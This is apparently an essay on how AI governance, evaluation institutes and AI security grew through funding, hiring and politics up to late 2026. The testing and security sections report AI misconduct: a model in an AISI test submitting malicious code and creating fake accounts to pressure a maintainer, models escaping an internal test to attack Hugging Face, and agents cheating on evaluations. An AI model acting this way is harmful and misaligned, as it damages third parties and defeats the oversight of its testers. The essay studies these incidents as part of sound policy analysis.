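Compute governance and private testing grew through many separate grants, contracts and careers. Government institutes grew in larger steps because a few politicians could approve an organisation and its budget together. Britain had no such body in March 2023, but by that November it had one with a chair, researchers and a place in government.

In October 2026, Britain's Treasury announced a package that included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. It also announced up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the lab to use their models, although credits cost a developer less than their face value.

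New institutes still need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people already worked on AI safety. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, led work on model alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

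When an institute hires people who already work on AI safety, it grows faster than the field does. Suppose 60 of AISI's first 100 technical staff had already worked on AI safety elsewhere. The field would have gained 40 people if their old employers left the posts empty, and 70 if they filled half of them with people new to safety. AISI describes its technical staff as coming from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, which doesn't show how many had worked on safety before.

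Moving from a university to AISI can still be worthwhile, because a researcher may gain access to unreleased models and to officials who can use the results. Some recruits are also new to the field. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director from September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

### New names and narrower mandates

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This took the institute further from Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, whose main worked example was bias in facial recognition.

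The change had less effect on research into catastrophic risk. AISI still studies whether models can copy themselves, carry out AI research without help or evade attempts to control them. It has also kept some of its broader social research, on how AI could influence people's views. Another part of the 2021 proposal has reappeared elsewhere in government, in the October 2026 package, which includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry.

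The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

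The centre's mandate limits evaluations to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also assigns it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, compare American and foreign AI, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Loss of human control is not listed. The centre could still study it through tests of cyber abilities, and its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, but staff have a weaker official reason to work on it than their British counterparts do.

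Neither body suffered deep cuts to its core funding after it was renamed. The largest threatened reduction was in the United States, where Congress rejected proposed cuts of 43 percent at NIST and kept $10 million for the centre, according to Almeida (2026) in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*.

### The American centre loses influence in 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release and conduct other research. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated and remained in place, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI then had access to models from five major developers, up from two in 2024, with no increase in its regular appropriation.

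The centre's political position was much weaker. In April the White House removed its new leader, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website that described the three new agreements, and gave no reason for the deletion. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

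Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to that last decision. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he noted that the reports came soon after an executive order of 2 June, which gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. He wanted the centre's research published where possible, because developers of models and benchmarks could use it.

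The restriction seems to have been partial or temporary, since by November NIST listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The assessment is weak evidence that the centre can speak freely about American developers, because publishing a foreign model's weaknesses is less awkward for the administration than publishing an American model's.

The June order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI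 Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the framework amounts to licensing in practice.

The centre apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the withdrawal, and its new head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders had more.

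Whittlestone and Clark had warned five years earlier that a government might easily set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government", and recommended beginning with questions that particular officials needed answered. They also predicted that governments without good information would make hurried decisions when a new system surprised them. In June 2026 the American government acted in a way that fits this prediction even though it had a capable testing team, because the people who decided did not have to consult that team.

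The centre's role may grow again, since it was reportedly going to play a "crucial" part in the new framework. Outsiders can't easily check how large its role is. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials would not explain how the arrangement works.

### Bills for a federal regulator

Congress could protect the centre by writing its tasks into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would do this and raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million. That is only $5 million more than the centre had in 2026, and less than the $28.0 million in NIST's own plan for the 2027 fiscal year. Supporters wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute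 for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do much the same work, slightly better.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further. It would authorise $100 million, ten times the regular appropriation, and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also have overridden many state AI laws.

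Three newer proposals avoid that dispute by leaving stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
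- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

A regulator that can block a release needs stronger evidence than an advisory centre does. The developer will challenge an unfavourable result, perhaps in court, so the government would need enough staff to repeat the test, rule out errors and explain why the model's ability is dangerous. If one of these bills passes, the United States will probably be short of government testers even if the centre doubles in size.

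### How many institutes can test a frontier model in depth

AISI does more testing than any other government body with a public record. By March 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT. It has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion and gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. AISI reports that it has also expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind.

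OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI, but none found by the American centre. Transformer cites this as evidence that AISI has been better at this work. The comparison may be unfair, because the American centre could have reported sensitive findings privately. Even so, developers benefit from AISI's tests when they fix the weaknesses it finds.

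Testing in depth is expensive. AISI warned in July 2026 that a cheap evaluation can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent:

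chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

The chance of at least one success is about 5 percent with 10 attempts and about 92 percent with 500. A tester who makes only 10 attempts will probably conclude that the model can't do it, but a real attacker may be able to afford 500. If each attempt costs $20, testing 100 such systems costs $20,000 with 10 attempts each and $1 million with 500. The larger test would spend about a fifteenth of the American centre's 2026 funding on one type of risk in one model.

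Testers also have to keep the model from doing harm during the test. In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI left Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with its internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) found that no harm resulted. If the best-funded institute can make this mistake, a new one with a few staff would need a lot of help before attempting similar tests.

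Most institutes have far less to work with than AISI. The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so members could practise together without a developer having to trust them with an unreleased product. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia all have or have announced institutes, but none has a public record comparable to AISI's of testing unreleased models from several leading developers.

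About ten governments have an institute or an equivalent office, if the European Union counts as one. Two of them, Britain and the United States, have standing agreements with most of the leading developers. Only Britain combines that access with a large staff and substantial computing power. The European office has the strongest legal powers, but its safety unit of just over 40 people also has to supervise companies' compliance. Governments now test AI systems, but most of their capacity to do so is in one British institute.

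Smaller institutes can do useful work without matching AISI. A Korean or Japanese team can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in its own language as reliably as in English, and an institute that does no testing can still explain other institutes' results to its ministers. One more evaluator may add a lot in a country where no one in government can interpret a technical report. At AISI in London, the same person would join more than 100 technical colleagues but would have much better access to models.

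In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office offered AISI's expertise to other countries and announced that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Sharing this expertise could save smaller countries the cost of building complete laboratories, but they would depend on the agreements AISI has negotiated with companies.

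The need for testing has grown since the institutes opened. In late November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell warned on behalf of AISI that AI might soon improve faster than people can oversee it, though they were highly uncertain (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI's directors have an interest in showing that their work is needed, but METR reached a similar view of the methods one leading company used.

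Proposals for government monitoring of AI have also expanded since 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark asked officials to study products that any customer could buy. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and hardware stocks, and protecting employees who reveal dangers. Without such rules, a company could train a dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Hiring more evaluators at AISI wouldn't prevent this, because AISI can test only the models it knows about.

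## What drove people and money in

In 2021 Open Philanthropy had more money for AI governance than it could find good uses for. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, attributed this to three bottlenecks. Very few people both cared about AI's long-term effects and had the skills for governance work. Those few couldn't agree on which goals were worth pursuing. He also found it hard to design research that would settle the disagreement unless the researchers already thought about the long term.

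### The bottlenecks of 2021

Muehlhauser estimated that "a few thousand" people would call themselves mainly longtermist, meaning they give priority to the very long-term future. About 6,500 people were active in effective altruism, and 40 percent of those surveyed chose the long-term future as their top cause, which gives 2,600. By comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Because there were so few longtermists, most of his governance grants went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share his outlook.

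By 2025, many people wanted to enter the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships that year, up from 9,700 in 2024. That is about seven applications for every longtermist in Muehlhauser's estimate, although some people presumably applied more than once and many may have had little interest in catastrophic risk. The number of fellows grew even faster, from 36 in 2024 to 81 in 2025 according to the talent section of GovAI's annual report (74 in the director's note), so applications per place fell from about 270 to between 220 and 245.

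Experienced people remained scarce. In an online Q&A, *AMA* (2023), two Open Philanthropy managers recalled hiring rounds in which they would probably have hired nobody, or far fewer people, without their top few candidates. One suspected that the organisation had set its bar too high. Muehlhauser (2026) explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, extended a deadline for the same kind of job in May 2026 because too few people had applied. Commenters on his post doubted the shortage. One thought that AI safety organisations must get at least ten qualified candidates for each job and were rejecting them for lacking a vague "fit".

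In 2023 the grantmaker also renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", because staff thought people didn't need to be longtermists to work on dangerous AI or pandemics. The group it wanted to reach now plainly included people who feared a disaster in the next ten years but had no view about the next million. Part of the growth since 2021 in any count based on motive may come from this wider definition.

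The disagreement about goals directly affected spending. Muehlhauser gave the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. In his illustration of the normal case, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units at $100,000 each, which may be too expensive to fund.

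At the end of 2020, Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals that he was confident would help. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues, who disagreed even about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. By October 2023 he had published 12 ideas for American AI policy, which he stressed were tentative.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had paid for research on the disagreement. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) asked 229 people with relevant knowledge how they would feel about money going to each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. The survey ran in October and November 2022, just before or as ChatGPT appeared. One of the organisers later commented under it that ChatGPT and later events had "majorly changed the landscape", so the survey had some odd omissions by the time people read it.

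A survey published a few months later found much more agreement on a narrower question. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups whether companies building highly capable AI should adopt 50 safety practices. Every practice but one had majority support, and the popular ones included tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. According to the full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), agreement on individual practices reached 98 percent, and 51 of the 92 people approached replied. The other 41 may have been less supportive.

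Berger (2024), the grantmaker's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the organization's staff and grantees still disagreed profoundly about how likely AI catastrophes were and what form they might take. But people who disagree about whether AI should advance faster can still want to know whether a new model can help make a virus. Funders could therefore support testing before anyone had settled the questions that had held Muehlhauser back.

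Funders also found it easier to hand research to outsiders, mainly because they could ask more concrete questions. In 2021 Muehlhauser wanted to know which policies would improve the long-term future, and he thought that people who weren't thinking about the long term would approach the subject from the wrong angle. Researchers don't need to think about the long term to test whether a model can break into a computer. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put spending on tests for AI agents at roughly $25 million. The British and American governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests.

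In the same year the grantmaker opened its first public call for AI governance proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered six subject areas and gave examples of suitable research projects, so applicants could see what the funder considered useful. A later round, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, accepted applications from universities, companies and non-profits anywhere in the world until January 2026, and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. By May 2026 the grantmaker had closed the call because its staff were too few to read all the proposals and wanted the time to find founders for new projects.

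### Public attention, money and fellowships

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. By September 2023, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving was describing a "global boom of interest in AI risk" in *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Politicians became willing to consider proposals that had seemed far-fetched a year earlier. Berger concluded in 2024 that AI risk was no longer as neglected in terms of attention, but that few other philanthropists were funding work on it.

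The products drew only part of the public attention. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Many leading researchers signed it, and newspapers around the world reported it. Open Philanthropy staff had helped find extra signatories before publication. People already in the field helped direct the new attention towards catastrophic risks, although they could hardly have attracted so much attention without ChatGPT.

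Political interest was also the first thing to fade. Berger reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments, the US Senate's forums on AI led to no significant law that year, and opponents of regulation organised. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of this by overreaching. Despite the decline in political interest, the number of people working on AI governance rose through 2025.

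Some of the money came from philanthropy. In May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,537,600 over two years, or about $1.3 million a year, for GovAI to do research and train newcomers. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about nine times that annual amount and almost double its 2024 spending.

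Open Philanthropy's grants for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. The money then stopped growing just as the public became interested. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and it paused new commitments in this area until early 2023. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of work on AI risk.

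Berger had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. When it disappeared, he cut his estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Because he assumes logarithmic returns where he lacks better data, this more than doubled his estimate of what an extra dollar would achieve. Within a few months, AI risk had therefore become more neglected in funding even as it drew more attention.

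*Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reports that for years grantmakers said they lacked good people and projects in AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what their designers intend. In 2023, within a month or two, the main limit became money instead, and one funding round received far more applications than it could support. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but the largest funder's account agrees with it.

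Large sums arrived only later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding:

| Year | Money committed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | |
| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 times the year before |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | At least 2.8 times the year before |

The grantmaker has no matching figure for 2023, when it gave over $750 million across all its causes. Berger wrote that its grants for catastrophic risks had not increased much that year because it was still hiring the staff to make them. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals don't show how much went to governance. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for a new organisation doing technical alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief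 scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a list from mid-2026, implies that funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $150 million in 2025 and would give almost $800 million in 2026. The list counts money twice when it passes through two funders, and many entries are guesses. Longview Philanthropy's $350 million, for example, was estimated by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. Another $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 and owns a large stake in OpenAI.

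Coefficient Giving attributes its faster spending partly to progress in AI. Its staff now expect very powerful systems sooner than they used to, citing agents that write software and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money. Progress in AI therefore drove both the public attention of 2023 and much of the funding of 2026, so the two are not fully independent causes.

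Fellowships helped some interested people get jobs in the field. About 60 percent of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, and most of the others went on to further study, temporary posts or different fields. If that rate holds for the 2025 fellows, they will fill 44 to 49 such jobs. GovAI lists former fellows at the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the US Senate and several think tanks. Open Philanthropy also paid individuals directly. Its *Support for career development and transitions* records $6.8 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, for careers addressing any catastrophic risk, not only AI. At $50,000 each, that would support about 135 people.

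### The three areas compared

The table takes the first well-known proposal in each area and the first lasting institution that did something similar. Both choices are debatable.

| | Compute governance | Frontier model evaluations | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger | American rivalry with China | Developers preparing to release much stronger models | Political alarm after ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
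| Main payer | Governments for export controls, philanthropists for research and secure hardware | Developers for tests of their own models, philanthropists for many outside testers | Taxpayers |
| Source of staff | Trade officials, lawyers, policy researchers and chip engineers | Machine learning researchers and engineers, some from AI companies | AI companies, universities, non-profits and the civil service |
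| Years from early proposal to institution | About 4 (2018 to the export controls of 2022) | Less than 1 (May 2023 to the first company policy that September) | About 2 (2021 to 2023) |
| Could the inflow reverse? | Yes for rules made by presidents or officials, but rivalry makes a full reversal unlikely | Yes, if companies weaken their policies or withdraw access | Yes, through budget cuts or a narrower mandate, though laws offer some protection |

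The figure for evaluations is the weakest because practice and theory developed together. The team that became METR started work in 2022, before the best-known proposal appeared. The four-year figure for compute governance is the time until export controls. No government yet uses location checks on chips to enforce its rules.

Public attention reached all three areas in 2023, but it can't have started all of them, because the American export controls came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Attention seems to explain the institutes best. The British government announced its taskforce the month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and a prime minister was unlikely to make AI safety a personal project while few voters had heard of it.

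Philanthropists also supported all three. They paid for CSET's work on the chip supply chain and for tests that the institutes now use. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists Cybench, a Stanford test of hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, a biology test, among these tests. It also names the Center for a New American Security and RAND as recipients of money for chip security research. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, later ran RAND and assigned a $6 million gift from Open Philanthropy to its Technology and Security Policy Center.

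Philanthropists paid for people and ideas that governments could use, but governments had much larger budgets and decided when to act, so the size of these grants doesn't explain which area filled first. CSET received $55 million in 2019, more than the flexHEG grants for secure chips would total in a decade, but the export controls that followed depended on the Commerce Department. Britain's institute could grow quickly because the government had already set aside £100 million.

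Fellowships expanded too late to explain how any of these areas began. GovAI had 36 places in 2024, when the export controls, the first company policies and the first two institutes were already in place. Fellowships may explain how the institutes and policy groups kept growing. They probably did less for export controls, since GovAI's examples of where its fellows went include no chip companies or export control offices.

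All three areas also had early proposals, and people took between a few months and four years to act on them. A proposal can shape what an institution does, though sometimes only years later, when someone needs it.

The best explanation for when these areas filled up is that powerful organisations needed the work for their own reasons, which didn't require accepting longtermism, and could pay for it. The US government wanted to limit China's access to chips, developers wanted to know what their models could do before releasing them, and the British government wanted to respond to a technology that had suddenly become a political issue.

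In compute governance, the same small group of researchers wrote about both export controls and on-chip mechanisms, with support from the same few philanthropists. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Lennart Heim about limiting access to computing power in 2023, the American export controls were eight months old, but secure hardware was mostly an idea. The US government backed the controls, while the hardware had no large customer. Nvidia introduced its tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies only in November 2026, when Congress was preparing to demand something similar.

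Technical difficulty may explain part of that gap. A location check has to withstand tampering by an owner who can take the chip apart, whereas officials can refuse an export licence using powers they already have. Evaluations were also easier to start, since a small team could begin with ordinary software. The comparison is therefore evidence that having a paying customer mattered, but it doesn't show how much. Because all three areas filled, they also can't be used to estimate how often an area stays small despite having a powerful customer.

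### Whether calling an area neglected helped to fill it

The clearest evidence comes from funders. Neglectedness is one of Open Philanthropy's three published criteria for choosing causes. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, when, according to Berger, other grantmakers almost entirely neglected the field. He thinks that without this early support, fewer people with AI experience could have helped in 2023 and policymakers would have acted more slowly. Berger was judging his own organisation's record, but CSET staff had moved to the White House before the export controls of 2022, which supports his case.

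Claims of neglect may also have brought in later donors. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy called AI safety "profoundly underfunded" and estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risk. It told prospective donors that it could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was making. Other funders' expected spending then rose about fivefold in a year. The timing is consistent with the appeal having had an effect, but about 40 percent of the expected increase is from the OpenAI Foundation, which got its wealth from OpenAI's restructuring and probably would have existed without the appeal.

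There is less evidence about individual careers. *AI Governance & Strategy*, a 2023 guide, drew on conversations in which professionals named the areas they considered most important or neglected, and was written in the hope that readers would work on them. Heim, who gave feedback on parts of the guide, moved into compute governance partly to test whether the subject suited an electrical engineer. His training seems to have mattered at least as much as any gap in the field.

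Career advisers soon had another argument for joining the field. 80,000 Hours pointed out in *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* that interest in regulating AI had grown after ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which might create opportunities for useful policy. It also thought that parts of the field might be "coalescing around some ideas". A reader persuaded by this was joining because governments had started to listen, rather than because nobody else was interested.

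Applications to GovAI also suggest that emptiness was not the field's main attraction. They nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, after several years of rapid growth, even as the field filled. Some applicants may still have believed that the field was neglected, since prominent organisations kept telling them so. But a subject in the news, with paid fellowships and well-known employers, attracts people who have never heard of neglectedness.

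Muehlhauser's hiring shows that calling an area neglected may draw few people in until it is clear what they would work on. He had led the AI governance grants since about 2019 and believed that few people shared his focus, which is usually a reason to expand quickly. He held back because his strategy kept changing and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might disappear. By 2022 he had far more work than he could handle, so he hired three people through unadvertised rounds. He later called it a mistake not to have started hiring by 2021. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so much of the pressure to hire must have come from earlier growth in the field and in AI itself.

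In 2021 he gave others similarly cautious advice, suggesting that they spend years building skills and credibility in government or at AI companies so that they would be ready when the most important decisions were made. He thought that this period, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Governments began making major decisions about AI in 2023, so someone who followed the advice from the start had about two years to prepare.

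McAleese counted 195 full-time equivalents at governance organisations founded in 2023 or later. Government bodies employed 85 of them, leaving 110 at groups that philanthropists could have created because they saw a gap. Even if all 110 jobs resulted from claims of neglect, they would make up little more than half of the total. This is only a rough upper limit on the effect of such claims, because older organisations also grew and some government staff had started their careers on philanthropic grants.

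Outside events therefore probably determined most of the inflow's size and timing, while claims of neglect had more influence on who was ready for it. That influence continued after 2023. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, and GovAI has lent staff to the British technology department and the OECD. The first American chip controls, which Nvidia soon got around, are an example of what can happen when officials have less of this help.

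## What became of the other areas called neglected

Compute governance, frontier model evaluations and AI safety institutes get attention today partly because they filled up. An area that nobody entered has no new institutes, budgets or laws to describe, so a history that covers only the areas that grew makes growth look more common than it was. Suppose people called 20 areas neglected in 2021 and 3 of them filled up. Someone who studied only those 3 would conclude that neglected areas always fill up, although only 15 percent did.

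The remedy is to follow every item on lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome. In *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, dated 3 June 2021, Anderljung and Carlier (2021) collected 18 ideas from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Four concerned computing power, and the others ranged from nuclear safety in China to mind-reading technology. In the forum post introducing the list, Anderljung and Carlier did not strongly claim that these were the top priorities. The list therefore shows what people at one institute thought worth doing, which is weaker than a claim of neglect.

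*AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, the September 2022 post with the estimate of 8 to 15 people, named eight kinds of work. Three were engineering to help enforce rules on AI, through hardware, software, or detecting heat and electromagnetic signals. The others were information security, forecasting, technical standards, grantmaking, and advising. The 2023 guide based on conversations with AI governance professionals listed five areas: model evaluations, compute governance, information security, policies on publishing research and sharing models, and communication about risk.

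The three lists have 31 entries in total, including three repeats. Information security and the question of who should have access to a model each appear twice, and the guide's entry on compute governance covers several items on the older lists. Of the remaining 28, 12 are single studies, such as a history of fears about nanotechnology. The main count covers only the other 16, because a study is a task to finish rather than an area that can fill up with organisations.

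An area counts as filled if, by 2026, at least three organisations had staff dedicated to it and it had a law, an official programme or regular funding. Staff count by the work they do, whatever their motive, so a security engineer who only wants to protect trade secrets is included. An area counts as doubtful if the evidence for either condition is weak. The test shows whether people and institutions arrived, but not whether there are enough of them.

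### Information security at AI companies

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* gave several reasons to care about information security. A thief could run an unsafe model, and a developer who feared theft might rush to release its model with little testing. Regulators need good security too, because companies will hesitate to share secrets with an agency that can't protect them. In 2023 the guide called the area "very neglected", and one security professional wanted to hear from anyone who cared about existential risk and might be willing to learn the subject.

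RAND, an American research institute, gave people in the area a shared scale for the security of model weights. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes five levels. Level 1 should stop attackers with little skill or money, and level 5 should plausibly stop the most capable state agencies. Chaver writes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all draw on the report. RAND later extended the scale to research insights, which are harder to protect than weights because employees carry them in their heads.

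Another group is trying to turn level 5 into something companies can build. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of around 40 people from across the industry. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* later reported over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data centre operators, but named only six staff. The task force wants American developers to be able to move to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first version of the standard in May.

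Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with existential risk in mind. She put their combined effort at 40 to 60 FTE. Even 40 FTE is more than twice the highest estimate for all technical governance work in 2022, though the two estimates are based on different definitions of the work.

Chaver counted 150 to 200 people protecting critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI and 30 to 40 working to prevent the theft of models and algorithms, but only 1 to 5 working on preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments. She thought people outside the AI safety community were very unlikely to work on that last problem. The shortage became more worrying in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks,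 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The companies have also hired for commercial reasons. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff, and warned investors that people with false identities apply for its jobs. Chaver's estimate probably leaves out many of these employees, because she counted work on existential risk and could easily have missed projects that companies keep private.

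Governments have become involved too. Europe requires the most capable models to be protected against theft. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models by training their own on those models' outputs (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

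Information security therefore passes the test, but it still needs people. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career review, describes a small field that is short of staff in every area, most of all in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. On 5 December, Mehta (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

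Hiring alone won't get them to level 5. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their research. Even with security engineers to design these measures, executives have to accept the delay. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

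The task force had warned that, without a change of course, developers would probably automate much of AI research before their security reached level 5. Anthropic's security was still at level 3 or lower when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the warning looks right for at least one company.

### Who gets access to a model

In Anderljung and Carlier's list, Toby Shevlane proposed research on how developers could let people use a model without giving them a copy. OpenAI already did this with GPT-3, which customers could use over the internet but not download. Shevlane wanted to learn from laboratories that make DNA to order, some of which screen requests for dangerous sequences. The 2023 guide added the question of which research findings a developer should publish.

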